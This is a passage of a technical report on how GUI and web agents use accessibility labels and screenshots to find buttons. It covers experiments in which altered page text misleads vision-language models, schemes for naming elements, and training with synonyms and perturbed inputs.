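An agent that has learned to read labels can still find a button that has moved or been renumbered. But the agent depends on the application to supply a label, and many applications supply a poor one or none.

### How often labels are missing

Every year, WebAIM, an accessibility organisation, checks the home pages of the million most popular websites with software that inspects each page after its scripts have run. In the 2026 edition, according to Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement*, 51% of home pages had missing form labels, 46.3% had empty links and 30.6% had empty buttons. These shares were slightly lower in the previous edition, at 48.2%, 45.4% and 29.6% (WebAIM, 2025).

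These counts include every page with at least one such fault. The 2025 edition also counted individual form fields, and 34.2% of them lacked a proper label, or about two of the six on an average home page. This overstates the problem for an agent, because WebAIM doesn't count placeholder text as a label, such as the grey hint "Search products" in an empty field, although an agent can often read it. Labels can also be present but useless. On 13.7% of pages, links had text such as "click here" or "more", with nearly seven of them per page on average.

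Android applications also have the opposite fault, descriptions of elements that are not visible on the screen. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a human check of RICO, a collection of Android screens published in 2017. The check found that 10.6% of the entries in the screens' structure matched nothing valid that was visible on the screen, and that 37.4% of screens had at least one such "ghost" entry.

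### One search button in four applications

Suppose an agent has typed "running shoes" into a text field and must now start the search. In four made-up applications, the right button looks like this:

| Entry in the accessibility tree | On the screen | Cue that still works |
|---|---|---|
| button "Search" | the word "Search" | exact word, meaning |
| button "Find" | the word "Find" | meaning |
| button, no label | a magnifier icon | icon, neighbouring elements |
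| button "Filter" | a magnifier icon | icon, neighbouring elements |

The second application defeats an agent that matches words, like the Save agent that pressed "Keep changes" only 16.8% of the time.

In the third, an agent that works from the screenshot needs to know what a magnifying-glass icon means, while an agent that reads only the tree has to infer the button's purpose from nearby elements, such as a preceding field with the hint "Search products". *Region4Web* does some of this work in advance by using a small language model to write a purpose for each group of elements in the tree, which might identify a search form even if its button has no label. With the full method, GPT-5.1's success rate on WebArena rose from 45.2% to 47.5%, but the method also shortened the page descriptions, so the written purposes may not account for all of the improvement.

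In the fourth application, the developer has mixed up two labels, so the funnel icon next to the magnifier is called "Search". An agent that relies on the labels will press the funnel when it needs to search. An agent that receives both the tree and the screenshot can avoid this mistake if it gives the screenshot enough weight.

### Setting the text against the screenshot

Zhang and colleagues measured whether models follow the screenshot or the text when the two disagree. They gave each model a screenshot, a text version of the page's structure and a multiple-choice question. Then they changed one value in the text but not the screenshot. In one case, the screenshot shows a control named "Reservations", but the altered text calls it "Budget Truck", a phrase from elsewhere on the page. The answer that matches the screenshot counts as correct.

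Zhang and colleagues tested seven models without further training. The table covers 120 questions about text on web pages. They also asked every question with the screenshot alone, to distinguish misreading the screenshot from reading it correctly but following the false text. The last column covers only the questions a model answered correctly from the screenshot alone, and gives the share on which it switched to the false text when given both.

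| Model | Right from the screenshot alone | Followed the false text | Switched after reading the screenshot correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 93% | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 92% | 72% | 69% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 90% | 61% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) | 86% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-VL (30 billion) | 85% | 77% | 71% |
| InternVL3 (8 billion) | 89% | 79% | 75% |
| OS-Atlas (7 billion) | 92% | 51% | 45% |

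All seven models could read the screenshots, so poor vision can't explain the switching. In Qwen2.5-VL, the single false value largely caused it. When Zhang and colleagues erased that value from the model's input, 63% of the misled answers went back to the screenshot's value, compared with 3% when they erased the same amount of text at random.

Two people who received both sources followed the false text in about 3% of cases. Their results aren't directly comparable with the models' because the people had to pick the value on the screen, whereas the models got a neutral prompt that didn't specify which source to use. Telling GPT-5.4 that the screenshot was authoritative cut its switching from 51% to 5%. Simply placing the screenshot before the text reduced how often it followed the false text from 55% to 24%.

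### Disagreements that nobody planted

Zhang and colleagues also collected 225 disagreements from 38 live websites and kept the 182 on which their annotators agreed. In some, the label for screen readers or the tooltip differed from the visible text. The four open models followed the label or tooltip in at most 8% of these cases. In others, the text was out of date because a clock or price ticker had changed before the software took the screenshot. The models gave the old value in 38% to 88% of these cases, but there were only 42, from 11 sites.

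The low figure for labels offers little reassurance about the magnifier called "Filter", which has no visible text. All the elements behind that figure had visible text, which is normally in the page's code too, so the models may have found the right answer there.

One test used 50 questions about Android icons, images and switches, with the text altered to describe each element as a text label. The five larger general-purpose models followed the screenshot in 80% to 98% of cases, but GPT-5.4-nano did so in only 42% and OS-Atlas in 40%. OS-Atlas was fine-tuned to act on listed elements, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that such training teaches a model to rely on the list. That is plausible, but they didn't test the model OS-Atlas was made from, so the fine-tuning may not be the cause. The questions also asked only what kind of element each one was, which is easier to identify than what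 an icon such as a magnifier does.

Two people confirmed that the elements described in 114 ghost entries were absent from the screen. Three of the four open models reported these elements as visible in 75% to 99% of cases. The fourth, Qwen3-VL, did so in only 19%, even though it was among the models most often misled by false text.

### Clicking on the wrong label

In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues recreated the mixed-up search button almost exactly. On screens from AndroidWorld and MiniWoB++, they swapped the text of two elements in the list, left the screenshot and coordinates unchanged, and told the model to click the element with a certain label. Three general-purpose models had to answer with the element's place in the list. They chose the element that had received that label in the swap in 80% to 93% of cases on Android and 95% to 100% on the web pages. With the correct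 text, they made mistakes in at most 5% of cases.

That form of answer makes the screenshot hard to use. A model that trusts the picture has to estimate where the visible label is and then look for the entry with matching coordinates. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the form of the answer, using Qwen2.5-VL on 256 Android cases:

| Form of answer | Clicked the swapped text | Wrong clicks with swapped text | Wrong clicks with correct text |
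|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | 11% | 50% | 43% |
| Element id | 64% | 84% | 12% |
| Place in the list | 90% | 95% | 4% |
| Text label | 98% | 100% | 2% |

Answering with coordinates protected the model from the false text, but the model missed too many targets for this to be worthwhile on ordinary screens. UGround and Aguvis, two models trained to answer with coordinates, did better. They followed the swapped text in 2% to 7% of cases. With correct text, they missed about 6% and 11% of targets on the web and about 20% to 23% on Android.

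In MiniWoB++ episodes where only the first screen had swapped text, agents whose first click followed the false text failed 97% to 100% of the time on tasks that needed two or more clicks. Some of these tasks may offer no way to recover from a wrong click, so agents could recover more often in real applications.

### Naming an element or pointing at it

*Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared text, screenshots and combinations of the two on VisualWebArena and WebArena, again without training the models. Of the 8,857 actions in which the agent named an element by its id, 88.9% succeeded, compared with 38.6% of the 2,138 in which it pointed with coordinates.

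Wei and colleagues attribute the low figure to their own code for coordinate clicks, so this gap is not evidence that pointing is worse in general. The high figure is also too high, because it leaves out another 4,564 actions by id that went through a fallback route, which worked only 16.1% of the time. When those are included, naming an element succeeded in about 64% of cases.

On whole tasks, too, neither screenshots nor the accessibility tree is clearly better. Qwen3-VL with 235 billion parameters completed 25.0% of tasks on a classified-ads site using screenshots alone and 17.4% using the accessibility tree. But on WebArena's forum tasks, it completed 19.2% using screenshots and 26.9% using the tree.

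Wei and colleagues also shuffled the element ids on recorded steps while keeping the page the same. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL chose a different element on 20.0% of steps, and the large one did so on 12.5%. The small model's choices would not otherwise have varied, since the locally run models gave identical results on all 133 steps replayed unaltered. An arbitrary number can therefore sway the choice of element before any training on the task, though the experiment involved no training and so doesn't show that the models had memorised anything.

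### Identifiers that carry meaning

If arbitrary numbers sway an agent, one alternative is to give the elements readable names. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *WEBSERV*, describe a training environment that does this. Its software goes through the page's code and handles each interactive element as follows:

1. It takes the visible text, the placeholder or the type of element and shortens it to a simple name.
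2. It puts the name of the enclosing element in front.
3. If two elements would still have the same name, it adds a number.

The login button might be named `sign_in.log_in`, and the agent clicks it by giving that name. A cookie notice at the top of the page would raise the button's number but not change its name. The software also recognises some clickable elements by how the mouse pointer changes over them, so it can find a magnifying-glass icon that the developer never marked as a button.

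These names help least when elements have no labels. The magnifier has no visible text or placeholder, so its name would presumably come from its type, as in `header.button`. If the header has several unlabelled icons, only the added numbers distinguish them, and the agent can memorise `header.button2` as easily as the number 7. The same could happen with ten "Add to cart" buttons in a list.

An agent can also memorise the readable part of an element's description. If every training site has a `header.search`, the agent can learn to write that name without looking at the page, and it will fail on a site where the name is `header.find`. This failure is easy to notice because a name that doesn't exist on the page produces no click. A memorised number is harder to notice, since a page with 40 numbered elements nearly always has a number 7, and clicking it does something. A memorised name is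 more dangerous when it exists on the page but belongs to something else, such as a search of the site's help pages.

Readable names are also harder to randomise than numbers. Replacing `header.search` with a random string removes its meaning, which was the reason for using it, as with the function names in *Hammer*. If an element has a good label, combining the label with a shuffled number gives the agent the same information as a readable name, without a fixed string to memorise. If the agent won't be trained further, the readable name may still be better because it stays the same when other elements appear.

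Lu, Huang and colleagues tested only prompted models. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet, WEBSERV reached 46.7% on shopping tasks from WebArena, 34.3% on a content-management site and 40.0% on GitLab. They credit the clean page descriptions for results like these, but their other single-prompt scores come from different models, and they ran no Claude model without WEBSERV. The results therefore don't show how much of the performance came from the element names rather than the rest of the software or the strength of the model.

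### Training with synonyms and translations

To make an agent rely less on exact words, software could change the label "Search" to "Find" in some training episodes and to "Look up" in others. The instruction should still use the word "search", because if it changed along with the label, the agent could still pick the right element by matching words. The software also needs to check that each new label doesn't conflict with others on the page. For example, "Store" can mean "Save", but on a shopping site it may already be the name of another link.

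Replacing labels with synonyms corrects a shortcut less strongly than shuffling element numbers does. When Save loses the number 7, another button gets it, so an agent that follows the number loses reward. When "Save" becomes "Keep changes", the page usually has no other "Save" button to mislead an agent that follows the exact word. In the worked example, the gradient for the exact word is zero in those episodes and still positive in the others. The agent learns the meaning because it needs it for the reworded buttons, but nothing reduces the weight on the exact word. Reducing that weight requires a decoy on some training pages, such as a "Save" button for a payment card next to the "Keep changes" button that the task requires.

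DOMNet's success on click-checkboxes-soft, the MiniWoB++ task with synonyms in its instructions, shows that a small network can learn to match synonyms to checkbox labels. But the word pairs came from the same task code in training and testing, so the network might not handle synonyms that weren't in its training data.

Translation changes all the labels at once, and many applications already come in several languages, with screenshots in each. But the buttons usually stay in the same order, so position becomes a more reliable cue than wording, and an agent could memorise where the buttons are. Translated training pages would therefore need varied layouts too. The model also has to know the language, and the small Llama-3 in B-MoCA failed on phones set to Korean. Neither translation nor varied layouts would help with icons that have no label.

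### Training with text and pixels together

Screenshots and labels can make up for each other when a label is missing or the picture is unreadable. When Zhang and colleagues blurred the target, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 answered 54% and 59% of questions correctly, close to chance. Adding correct text raised their accuracy to 95% and 100%.

Supplying both a screenshot and text does not guarantee better results. Wei and colleagues tested eight combinations of task set and model. A screenshot with marks and text did best in four, text alone did best in three, and one was a tie. In five of the eight, the differences were small enough to be noise, since repeating a run changed the outcome of 12% to 14% of tasks.

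Zhang and colleagues tried a check that needs no training. Before each click, the model examines a cropped picture of the element it has chosen, and if the picture doesn't show the goal, it searches the other elements. On MiniWoB++ with swapped text, the check reduced wrong actions from 96–100% to 56–75% and added about two model calls per action. On crowded Android screens, 68% to 94% of actions were still wrong. Instructing the models to rely on the screenshot had worked well when GPT-5.4 only answered questions, but it barely changed where the open models clicked.

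Training could teach an agent when to trust each source, but only if the sources sometimes disagree. If the text and the screenshot always match, the agent can earn full reward from the text alone and never learn to use the screenshot, just as the Save agent never needed the label. An experimenter could delete some labels, swap others and blur parts of the screenshot before the agent receives them. The application would stay the same, so its reward would still be valid. But the choice of which labels to delete must not depend on the right answer. If the software removed labels only from the elements the agent should click, the agent could learn to click whatever has no label.
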